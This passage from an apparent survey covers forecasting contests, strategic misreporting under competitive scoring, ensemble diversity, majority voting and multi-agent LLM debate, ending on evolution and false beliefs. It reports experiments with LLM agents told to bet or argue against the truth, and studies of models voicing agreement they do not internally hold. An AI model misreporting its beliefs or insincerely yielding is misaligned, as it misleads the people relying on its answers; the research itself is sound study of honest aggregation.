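The paradox also depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 10 or 15 points, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, because luck could then raise even the best forecasters' scores. The winners were still less concentrated among the most accurate contestants than one might expect.

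Aldous considers independent errors the model's least realistic assumption. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts cover fewer of the possible combinations of lucky errors. There is also evidence that contests can identify real skill. Aldous cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two further years, across hundreds of questions. If their success had been mostly luck, their results should have fallen back toward the average.

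### When good forecasters misreport

A forecaster that understands how contests work can gamble deliberately. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes that an event is 80% likely, and a rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, it believes it has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event does not happen. If it reports 91%, it believes it has an 80% chance, because it wins whenever the event happens.

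*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses contests between two forecasters who care about both their score and beating each other. These forecasters typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but a decision maker who knows about the competition can correct for the exaggeration.

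Exaggeration may even improve the combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones. But they note that more sophisticated methods do better than simple averages in practice, and these can use honest reports.

Some contestants do play this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the machine-learning competition platform Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

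Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much forecasters can gain by distorting their forecasts. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution behind each question competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the forecast on one question, and 17.3% when distorting two. These gains are probably slight overestimates, because they come from the best of many simulated distortions. The incentive to distort the forecast on a single question was much weaker in contests with more than about ten questions.

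A second simulation used a contest with ten yes-or-no questions. The forecasters who reached the top five most often were skilled ones who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled honest forecasters came last, behind even a group of unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky. In a third simulation, with 100 contestants and 30 numerical questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while forecasters whose answers were slightly off-centre did so about 15% of the time.

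Competing for rank also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know, because others can use the information to overtake them. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on Metaculus who had started commenting less for this reason, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. They worry that forecasters who share information will gradually fall behind those who only read what others share.

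A flawed score can add to these problems. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, which recruited superforecasters from its top 2%, was using an improper score. The platform averaged each forecaster's penalty over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening exactly two weeks from now and can't happen at any other time, and the question stays open for a year if it doesn't happen. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for those two weeks.

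### Why the best forecaster may hedge

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved that honesty is not always nearly optimal, even in contests with many events, because a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to play safe. Many people had assumed that enough events would make honesty nearly optimal.

In a version of their example, each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster knows which, while its rivals know only that the two are equally likely, so they always say 50%. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, it wins as long as the less likely outcome occurs in fewer than 30% of the events. If it reports 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, it wins as long as that share is below 40%. This raises its average penalty from 0.09 to 0.13, but in a contest with 33 events it reduces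 the chance of losing from about 1 in 950 to about 1 in 780,000.

Monroe and colleagues showed that in settings like this, no equilibrium is close to honest, no matter how many events there are. But the incentive to misreport can be tiny. In the 33-event contest, hedging raises the informed forecaster's chance of winning by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it might well report honestly if it cared even slightly about its score or avoiding the effort of strategizing.

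Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two competitors report almost honestly. Both must think they have a reasonable chance of winning and be quite uncertain about how their scores will compare. A small improvement in score then raises the chance of winning by a roughly constant amount, so each forecaster does best by improving its expected score. With several strong competitors, each has to beat the best score among the others, and the researchers expect this would make them exaggerate again.

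A contest can therefore select the best forecaster even if the forecasts it collects are dishonest. Monroe and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the best forecaster wins most long contests even when everyone is strategic. This might be good enough for a company that only wants to know which model to keep, but not for one that also wants to use the forecasts submitted during the contest.

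### Awarding points by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Any number of events has only finitely many combinations of outcomes, and a forecaster either wins or doesn't under each one. But the forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must give exactly the same chance of winning.

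Their solution is the lottery that Freeman and colleagues adapted for repeated forecasts, which awards one point per event. With n forecasters, each one's chance of getting the point is

1/n × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. The formula adapts a payment scheme from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, a 2004 paper by Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak, which rewarded each forecaster according to how far its score exceeded the average of the others. As with the weighted-score update, a forecaster's report affects only its own score, so honesty maximizes its chance of a point.

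The forecaster with the most points wins the contest. This last step selects by rank again, but gambling no longer helps. A forecaster either gets the point for an event or doesn't, so its report can change only the probability of getting it. Raising that probability always improves the forecaster's chance of winning the contest.

The argument holds only if forecasters believe that learning about one event would tell them nothing about the others. Elections in neighbouring states, for example, tend to go the same way. A forecaster's point in one state matters most if the forecasting contest is close, and how close it is may depend on which party did well elsewhere. The forecaster then has a reason to shade its report toward the outcome it expects in that state if the contest is close. Witkowski and colleagues also describe a version that keeps forecasters honest even when events are related.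 It picks one event at random and awards the whole prize through that event's lottery. But with 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster would win this version at most 2% of the time.

### How many events a contest needs

The lottery adds a lot of noise. In the coin contest with 100 wild gamblers, the honest forecaster is only about 25% more likely than a gambler to get each point, and each contestant gets a point only about once in a hundred tosses. The honest forecaster would need about 10,000 tosses to have an even chance of finishing with the most points, compared with about 25 tosses in an ordinary contest.

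Witkowski and colleagues showed that the lottery picks the best forecaster almost every time if there are enough events, but their proof requires a number of events that grows roughly with the square of n, the number of contestants. Frongillo and colleagues found that the number needed is closer to n ln n. They also proved that no honest contest that awards one point independently for each event can do much better. Even if one forecaster is always certain and right while all the others are certain and wrong, the perfect forecaster gets each point with probability only 2/n. In a short contest, one of the others is likely to get more points by luck.

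They reduced the number further by giving up exact honesty. Their method adds up each forecaster's scores over the whole contest and picks the winner at random, with probability proportional to e^(η × total score), the same formula Hedge uses to set weights. No single forecast can change anyone's chances by much, whereas in an ordinary contest a tiny change in a forecast can decide who wins. For small η, a forecaster's chance of winning is also nearly linear in its score on each event, so the forecaster has little reason to gamble. As in a pool that uses Hedge, reports should stay within 4η of beliefs.

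The table below shows how many events are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Method | Honesty | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total score wins | Assumed | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Lottery, original proof | Exact | 18 million | 270 billion |
| Lottery, improved proof | Exact | 440,000 | 68 million |
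| Weighted random draw | Within 1 percentage point | 170,000 | 260,000 |

With the weighted draw, the number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants, as it does in an ordinary contest where everyone is honest. Strategic behaviour therefore multiplies the number needed by only a constant, but that constant is over 100. Landgraf's contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 events, far fewer than any of the honest or nearly honest methods would need for this guarantee. The guarantee is also rather weak, because its tolerance is 0.1, and on Aldous's questions someone who always says 50% has a mean squared error of only 0.08. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 would require a hundred times as many events. These figures are all for the worst case, and a real contest might find the best forecaster much sooner.

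### Scoring forecasters against one another

Organizers seem unwilling to choose winners at random. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that, as far as they know, nobody has used either the lottery or the weighted draw in a serious competition. They trace both the wrong winners and the misreporting to the noise in outcomes. If a contest could score forecasters directly against the true probabilities, then under fairly broad assumptions each forecaster's best policy would be to report honestly, provided that the others did too. (This is compatible with Witkowski and colleagues' theorem, which required honesty to be best whatever the others reported.)

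The true probabilities are unknown, so Srinivasan and colleagues estimate them from the forecasts. To score a contestant on a question, they find the combination of the other contestants' forecasts that best matches the outcomes of the other questions. They then apply that combination to the question being scored and measure how far the contestant's forecast is from the combined forecast. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% would get a Brier penalty of 0.88 in an ordinary contest, but only 0.0004 under this method if the other forecasts combined to 4%.

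On real forecasting data, this method predicted contestants' performance on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. Srinivasan and colleagues could not fully analyse its incentives, because each contestant's report also affects how the method scores everyone else. The method also changes what a contestant must do to win. If a contestant correctly forecasts 90% using information nobody else has, and the others' forecasts combine to 50%, the method penalizes that forecast but would have given 50% a perfect score.

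## Averages, votes and group discussion among models

Most of the rules so far score a forecaster on its own record. The accuracy of a pool also depends on how its members' errors combine, so a forecaster with a mediocre record can improve an average more than one with a better record would.

### Choosing members by what they add

Suppose several models forecast tomorrow's temperature and the company uses their average. Whatever the outcome,

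squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread among the members

where the spread is the members' average squared distance from their own average. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this formula to a 1995 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. To prove it, write each member's error as the error of the average plus the member's distance from the average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages out to zero because the distances from the average add up to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

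Suppose the company has one model whose errors have a variance of 1 and wants to add a second. It has two candidates, neither of which tends to forecast too high or too low.

| Candidate | Its error variance | Correlation with the first model's errors | Average error of the pair | Spread | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Less accurate | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

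The more accurate candidate nearly duplicates the first model, so it hardly improves the average. The less accurate one makes larger errors, but they often cancel the first model's. It would remain the better choice as long as its error variance was below 2.8. A company that builds a good ensemble may therefore drop an honest agent that is as accurate as any it keeps.

The formula holds only for squared error, which includes the Brier score. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives similar formulas for many other losses, but each loss requires its own way of combining the forecasts.

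Rewarding agents for what they add to the group forecast would also undermine honesty. Suppose one model reports a 70% chance of rain, and a second model takes that report into account and still estimates 60%. If the second model's reward depends on the Brier score of their average, its best report is 50% rather than 60%, because that brings the average to its own estimate.

### How many votes a panel really has

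The classic result on voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters on a yes-or-no question err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. When voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of nine voters is right only 27% of the time.

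When there are more than two options, each voter only has to be more likely to pick the right answer than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that the most common answer is then almost certainly right if there are enough independent votes. But if each voter picks the right one of four options with probability 40% and the next most popular with probability 30%, their bound guarantees nothing until there are more than 400 votes.

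Copies of one language model violate the independence assumption even if they never communicate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on two thirds of questions and a 20% chance on the rest. One copy is right about 67% of the time. Nine copies almost always get the first kind of question right and the second kind wrong, so their majority is also right about 67% of the time.

A common way to measure this problem is the effective number of independent forecasters,

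N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The average of N equally accurate forecasts has the same error variance as the average of this many independent ones. The two highly correlated models in the table, for instance, are worth 2/1.9, or 1.05. As N grows, the number approaches 1/ρ. In the example of the nine copies, ρ is 0.49, so no quantity of copies is worth more than about two independent forecasters. For votes the formula is only a rough guide, and here it is too generous, since nine copies voted no better than one.

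### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation among language models trading with one another. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer, and the copies traded through a Hanson-style automated market maker.

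The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's answer was right about 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer raters liked best. They compared Tulu 3, another open-weight model, just before and just after this training.

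| Model | Error correlation, before → after | Ten copies worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 → 0.80 | 1.7 → 1.2 | 64% → 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 → 0.75 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 68% → 78% |

A third pair of models showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, so many of its errors were probably random guesses.

Preference training made the copies more alike, but it may not have given them new misconceptions. When a model answers more consistently, its copies' errors become more correlated, even if the questions it tends to get wrong stay the same. When Begin and colleagues made Llama choose its words less randomly, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.85, while accuracy barely changed. The larger Tulu model became ten percentage points more accurate after preference training, which is more than a pool of copies is likely to gain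 from extra independence.

### Adding dishonest agents

Begin and colleagues then replaced some of the honest agents with dishonest ones instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a group discussion in which dishonest agents argued for the answer they thought was wrong. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market accuracy | Discussion accuracy |
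|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Discussion worked better than the market when few agents were dishonest and worse when many were, although the margins of error overlap in every row except the last. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread faster than honest agents can correct them. Selection probably played a part too, because agents in the market kept their winnings from one question to the next. Those that bet against the truth tended to lose money and therefore influence over the price. In the discussion, every agent kept an equal vote however often it had been wrong.

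In another test, software cancelled a dishonest agent's bet whenever the true answer already cost more than 65 cents. With one honest agent among ten, accuracy rose from 58% to 75%. Begin and colleagues read this as evidence that high prices deter manipulators. But the agents did not choose to hold back, and the software had to know the true answer to apply the rule.

All of these models are small by late-2026 standards, and nearly all of the evidence comes from one set of questions, TruthfulQA. It targets misconceptions that models pick up from the same human writing, so their errors may be more correlated there than on other questions.

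### What discussion adds to a vote

In a group discussion, which many papers call multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then usually vote. No agent leaves the pool, but a correct answer can still disappear if the agents that gave it switch to a different one.

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after discussion. The table shows average accuracy. For discussion, it uses whichever of three formats did best after two rounds.

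| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Discussion helped slightly on some tasks, such as medical questions, but on average it undid part of the gain from voting. The worst case was arithmetic, where one copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time and a vote among five was right 99%. When every agent could read all the others' answers, accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after five.

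Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model much like the urn in Massari's market. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its tally. After reading the others' answers, it adds them to its tallies. Suppose the correct answer has a share p of an agent's tallies, which total S. If each of the n answers it reads is also correct with probability p, the expected new share is

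(pS + pn) ÷ (S + n) = p

On average, discussion does not change how likely an individual agent is to be right. But it makes the agents more alike, and once they all agree, a vote is no more accurate than any one of them.

The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, although exchanging reasons is the main purpose of discussion. The theorem therefore can't show that good arguments are useless. The theorem does fit the data, in which agents' average accuracy stayed about the same from round to round.

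When Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct, average accuracy for Qwen rose to about 83%. They describe this as an upper limit on what discussion could achieve, because the method requires knowing the right answers. Part of the gain comes from letting agents guess repeatedly and keeping any correct guess. Two practical versions, in which agents tended to keep or adopt the majority's answer, reached about 76%, no better than voting without discussion.

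Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found much larger gains on logic puzzles. Teams of models had to work out which players were knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). The teams solved 17% of four-player puzzles before discussion and 69% afterwards. On eight-player puzzles, they went from 3% to 36%. But the agents worked through each puzzle one player at a time, with a chance to revise after each, and a stronger model could break ties. The experiment had no control group of agents that took the same steps alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading others' arguments.

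Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, compared discussion with reconsidering alone. They put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, and a vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. When the copies disagreed, they reconsidered, either alone or after reading one another's reasoning. Accuracy rose to 77.35% in both cases, but reading the others' reasoning used 57% more text. The agents had only one round of discussion, and copies of the same model may gain little from one another's reasoning.

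### How disagreement disappears

Agents in a discussion seldom overturn a majority. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, an agent that started in a correct majority stayed correct at least 97% of the time. An agent that started in a wrong majority ended up correct 34% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for GPT-5 mini, and less than 4% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These reversals were rare, but they were more strongly associated with a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

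In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) followed this process round by round. Seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. When a model changed its verdict, it moved toward the majority of its peers 96% of the time.

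The group's mistakes also became harder to spot. Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them.

These figures cover only 291 of the 600 programs. Shu dropped the rest because at least one model gave an unreadable answer at some stage, and the dropped programs were much more contentious. Most of the unreadable answers came from one model, though, and the pattern was the same when Shu left that model out.

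Much of this happened without any peers, so it wasn't all conformity. When Shu asked the models to take a second look, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did after a full discussion. Showing them their peers' verdicts without the reasoning raised this to 91.5%. When Shu showed them random verdicts with stock justifications, 90% of the models' changes followed the random majority. So most of the changes would have happened without peers, but the peers' verdicts influenced their direction.

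Hao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. On questions where copies of GPT-4o disagreed, the agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to a peer's answer when they could see what the others had said. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Following peers thus helped slightly more often than it hurt. The benefit was limited partly because nearly half of the agents that had kept a wrong answer when alone had no peer with the correct one.

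Longer discussions eliminate almost all of the remaining independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss questions for twelve rounds, and compared them with copies that reconsidered alone for just as long. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the three discussing agents ended up worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, while those that reconsidered alone were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. In three-round discussions, accuracy was about one percentage point higher than in a vote on the first answers for two of the three models, and the gain for the third was too small to distinguish from zero. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 points more common among agents that discussed than among agents that reconsidered alone.

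### Do agents that yield change their minds?

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have been persuaded, or it may be stating an answer it doesn't believe. In the second case, the discussion has made the agent dishonest, in the sense used here, as well as wrong.

Batra and colleagues found signs that agents often switch answers before they have reasoned about the change. They interrupted agents that were about to switch, just after the agents had read their peers' messages, and demanded an immediate answer. With Qwen3.5 9B, this answer matched the eventual one 65% of the time, compared with 22% for changes made without peers. The explanation the agent then wrote therefore often elaborated on a choice it had already made. Still, the agents did more than copy answers, since for the same model the peers' reasoning accounted for 69% of a message's influence and the stated answer for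 the rest.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models for traces of the original view. They used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify the country as Spain, which nobody mentions. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, which was the answer to another question with a different intermediate step.

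When the model answered again, Ni and Zou examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model is ready to produce. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the test data. They measured how often the original intermediate step appeared among the lens's top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated step.

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Trace of original step, in points | Gave in when earlier answer was hidden | Trace when hidden, in points |
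|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the step behind their original answer. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from it, all four models still represented the step, so they were not just reading it from their own earlier answers. Artificially strengthening the original step brought back the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of cases in the two Qwen models, but had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

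This suggests insincere agreement, but a model can represent something without believing it. Agents that gave in also represented the intermediate step behind their peers' answer, and the experiment did not test whether individual agents represented both steps at once. When Ni and Zou let copies of each model discuss questions freely, a vote counting the answers that the lens favoured after the first round was no more accurate than one counting the answers that the agents gave.

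Conformity in the experiment also depended heavily on details of the set-up. Qwen3.5 4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and 89% when it could not. Showing agents their own previous answers is therefore an easy way to protect dissent in some models, but Llama gave in more often when it could see its answer.

### Mixing model families

Using models from different developers can make errors less alike. In Begin and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At those correlations, ten copies of one model would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families to about 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, achieved nearly as much, raising the equivalent number of forecasters from 1.6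 to 2.05 without reducing accuracy.

Even a wide mixture of models may not do much better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that level of correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if the judges had been independent.

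The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge takes test questions with known answers, and without them a panel is still safer than a judge picked at random. On the main dataset, the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by more elaborate methods, recovered at most 11% of the loss from correlation.

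This remedy may become less effective as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answers. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection.

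### Keeping the first votes, and overruling majorities

A group can also record its members' votes before they discuss anything. This takes no extra work, and on Choi and colleagues' benchmarks the first vote was usually as accurate as any later one. Close votes also help identify likely mistakes. Across all 600 of Shu's programs, the panel was right 65% of the time when it split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise, so a company could send close votes to a human or run further tests. Almost no votes were close after discussion.

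Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests on each program. Before discussion, this changed the outcome in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, always for the better, but after discussion it never did. But the eight corrections involved only two programs, so the stronger argument for keeping the first votes is that they identify the doubtful cases.

Discouraging agents from following their peers seems to do little to improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to think independently. Harmful and helpful switches both became less common, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

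A better intervention would overrule the majority only when the minority is likely to be right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers discussed 1,754 questions and ended up split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of these cases, about a quarter. Across all the questions, majority voting was right 74.3% of the time, and a perfect rule for choosing between the two sides would have raised that to 84.3%.

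He and colleagues trained a small statistical model to recognize when the dissenter was right, using features such as how often agents had endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter had brought in new arguments, and whether members of the majority had switched without giving a reason. The model overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o judged the same discussions directly, it overturned 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

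The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each of six benchmarks after seeing which worked best. With one cut-off for all six, also chosen in hindsight, the gain was 1.1 points. The rule leaves more than three quarters of the correct dissenters overruled, and it can learn only from questions whose answers are known.

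## When evolution favours false beliefs

Unlike votes and scores, which depend on what agents say, natural selection depends on what organisms do, because their behaviour affects how many offspring they leave. An animal can act successfully on a false belief, so evolution favours accurate beliefs only to the extent that they lead to better behaviour than false ones.

### When selection works like inference

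Suppose a plant makes two kinds of seed. One kind survives only in wet years and the other only in dry years, and every surviving seed grows into a plant that makes α new seeds. If 60% of a lineage's seeds are the wet-year kind, its numbers change by a factor of 0.6α after a wet year and 0.4α after a dry one. The mix of seeds works like a forecast, and the lineage's reproductive success, or fitness, is proportional to the probability the forecast gave to that year's weather. The replicator equation therefore matches Bayes' theorem here, as it did in the betting market.

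Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, show that the long-run growth rate of such a lineage is

ln α − H − D

where H measures how unpredictable the environment is and D is the relative entropy of the lineage's forecast. Only D differs between lineages, so the most accurate one takes over, just as the most accurate Kelly bettor does. The match with Bayes' theorem is exact only for asexual populations in discrete generations, without mutation or random drift.

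The plant has no beliefs. In another example from Bettencourt and colleagues, a type doubles its numbers in one environment and halves them in another. Dividing these growth factors, 2 and 0.5, by their sum gives 80% and 20%, so the type can be modelled as a forecaster who considers the first environment 80% likely. That "forecast" describes how well the type does in each environment. An animal that privately expected something else would grow in numbers at the same rate if it behaved the same way.

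### Unequal errors

Suppose an animal hears a rustle that might be a predator. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 10 units of fitness. If it flees and there isn't one, it loses 1. When the chance of a predator is p, the animal loses 10p on average by staying and 1 − p by fleeing, so it should flee whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Most of its escapes may then be false alarms.

An animal could arrive at this policy in two ways. It could have calibrated beliefs and flee when it thinks the chance of a predator is above 9%. Or it could flee only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, but overestimate the odds tenfold. When the true odds are 1 to 10 (a chance of about 9%), it believes they are even, so it starts fleeing at the same point.

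| Animal | Rustle with a 5% chance of a predator | Rustle with a 20% chance of a predator |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, flees above 9% | Stays, average cost 0.5 | Flees, average cost 0.8 |
| Exaggerates the odds tenfold, flees above 50% | Believes 34%, stays, average cost 0.5 | Believes 71%, flees, average cost 0.8 |
| Calibrated, flees above 50% | Stays, average cost 0.5 | Stays, average cost 2.0 |

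The first two animals always behave alike, so only luck can change their relative numbers. The third animal's beliefs are as accurate as the first's, but it dies out because it acts on them badly.

A comment on the blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke published in 1993, in which an animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives because of the mistake. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and ran at 30 feet would survive just as often.

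### What breaks the tie

The animal with exaggerated fears does badly when it uses the same belief for another decision. Suppose it also has to decide whether to leave its food where it is or move it, and either mistake means a loss of 1. It should move the food only if the chance of a predator is above 50%. When the true chance is 20%, the calibrated animal leaves the food, with an average loss of 0.2. The fearful animal believes the chance is 71% and moves it, with an average loss of 0.8.

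Evolution could correct this by raising the fearful animal's threshold for moving food to 91%. But it would need a separate correction for every decision that depends on the belief, whereas a calibrated animal only needs to know how harmful each mistake is. Varied tasks therefore favour accuracy, especially if new ones keep appearing.

The correction is possible only because the fearful animal still distinguishes larger dangers from smaller ones. If its senses merged the two, no threshold could separate them again. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of loss in a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The task is to name the left digit. An agent that can only tell the first two states from the last two has one bit of information and is always right. Another agent recognizes 01 and 11 but confuses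 00 with 10. It has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75% of the time.

So an agent that knows less about the world can do better if it knows the right things. But Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also show that new distinctions never hurt an agent that keeps its old ones, uses them all well and gives up nothing to get the new ones. They checked all 135 such comparisons in their model, and the extra distinctions improved the agent's accuracy in 90 and made no difference in the other 45. Which of two agents did better often depended on the range of tasks. In 59% of the pairs that differed in one component and did not always score the same, one agent did better on some single task and the other did better on some mixture of tasks.

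In reality, distinguishing between states uses resources. In the same model, an agent that perceives nothing is right half the time, and one that can pick out a single state from the other three is right 75% of the time. The second agent uses 0.81 bits, so its perception is worth having only if the resources used per bit are worth less than about 0.31 of a correct answer. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) argue that simplified perception can improve fitness by saving time and energy. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) accounts for the resources perception uses when calculating fitness, and predicts that, as environments grow more complex, perception will tend to stall at a threshold between high and low fidelity.

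For the animal that hears a rustle, knowing for certain whether a predator is there is worth at most the average loss from its best guess. If the chance of a predator is 20%, the best guess is to flee, which loses 0.8 on average, so the truth is worth at most 0.8. If the chance is 1%, the best guess is to stay, which loses only 0.1 on average, and even a quick look may not be worthwhile. Accuracy is worth most near the 9% threshold, where fleeing and staying have the same average loss.

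### Overconfidence

A false belief may also help its holder when success depends on what rivals do. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled two animals that can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. Neither animal can judge the other's strength exactly, and each claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger. An overconfident animal overestimates its own strength by a fixed amount.

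Suppose each animal overestimates or underestimates its rival by the same amount, with equal probability. A little extra confidence can then change its decision in two situations:

- It has overestimated a weaker rival and is about to give up a prize it would win. Claiming gains r, and the rival fights back only half the time, because it may also have overestimated its opponent. The average gain is r − c/2.
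- It has underestimated a stronger rival. Claiming leads to a fight that it loses, at a cost of c.

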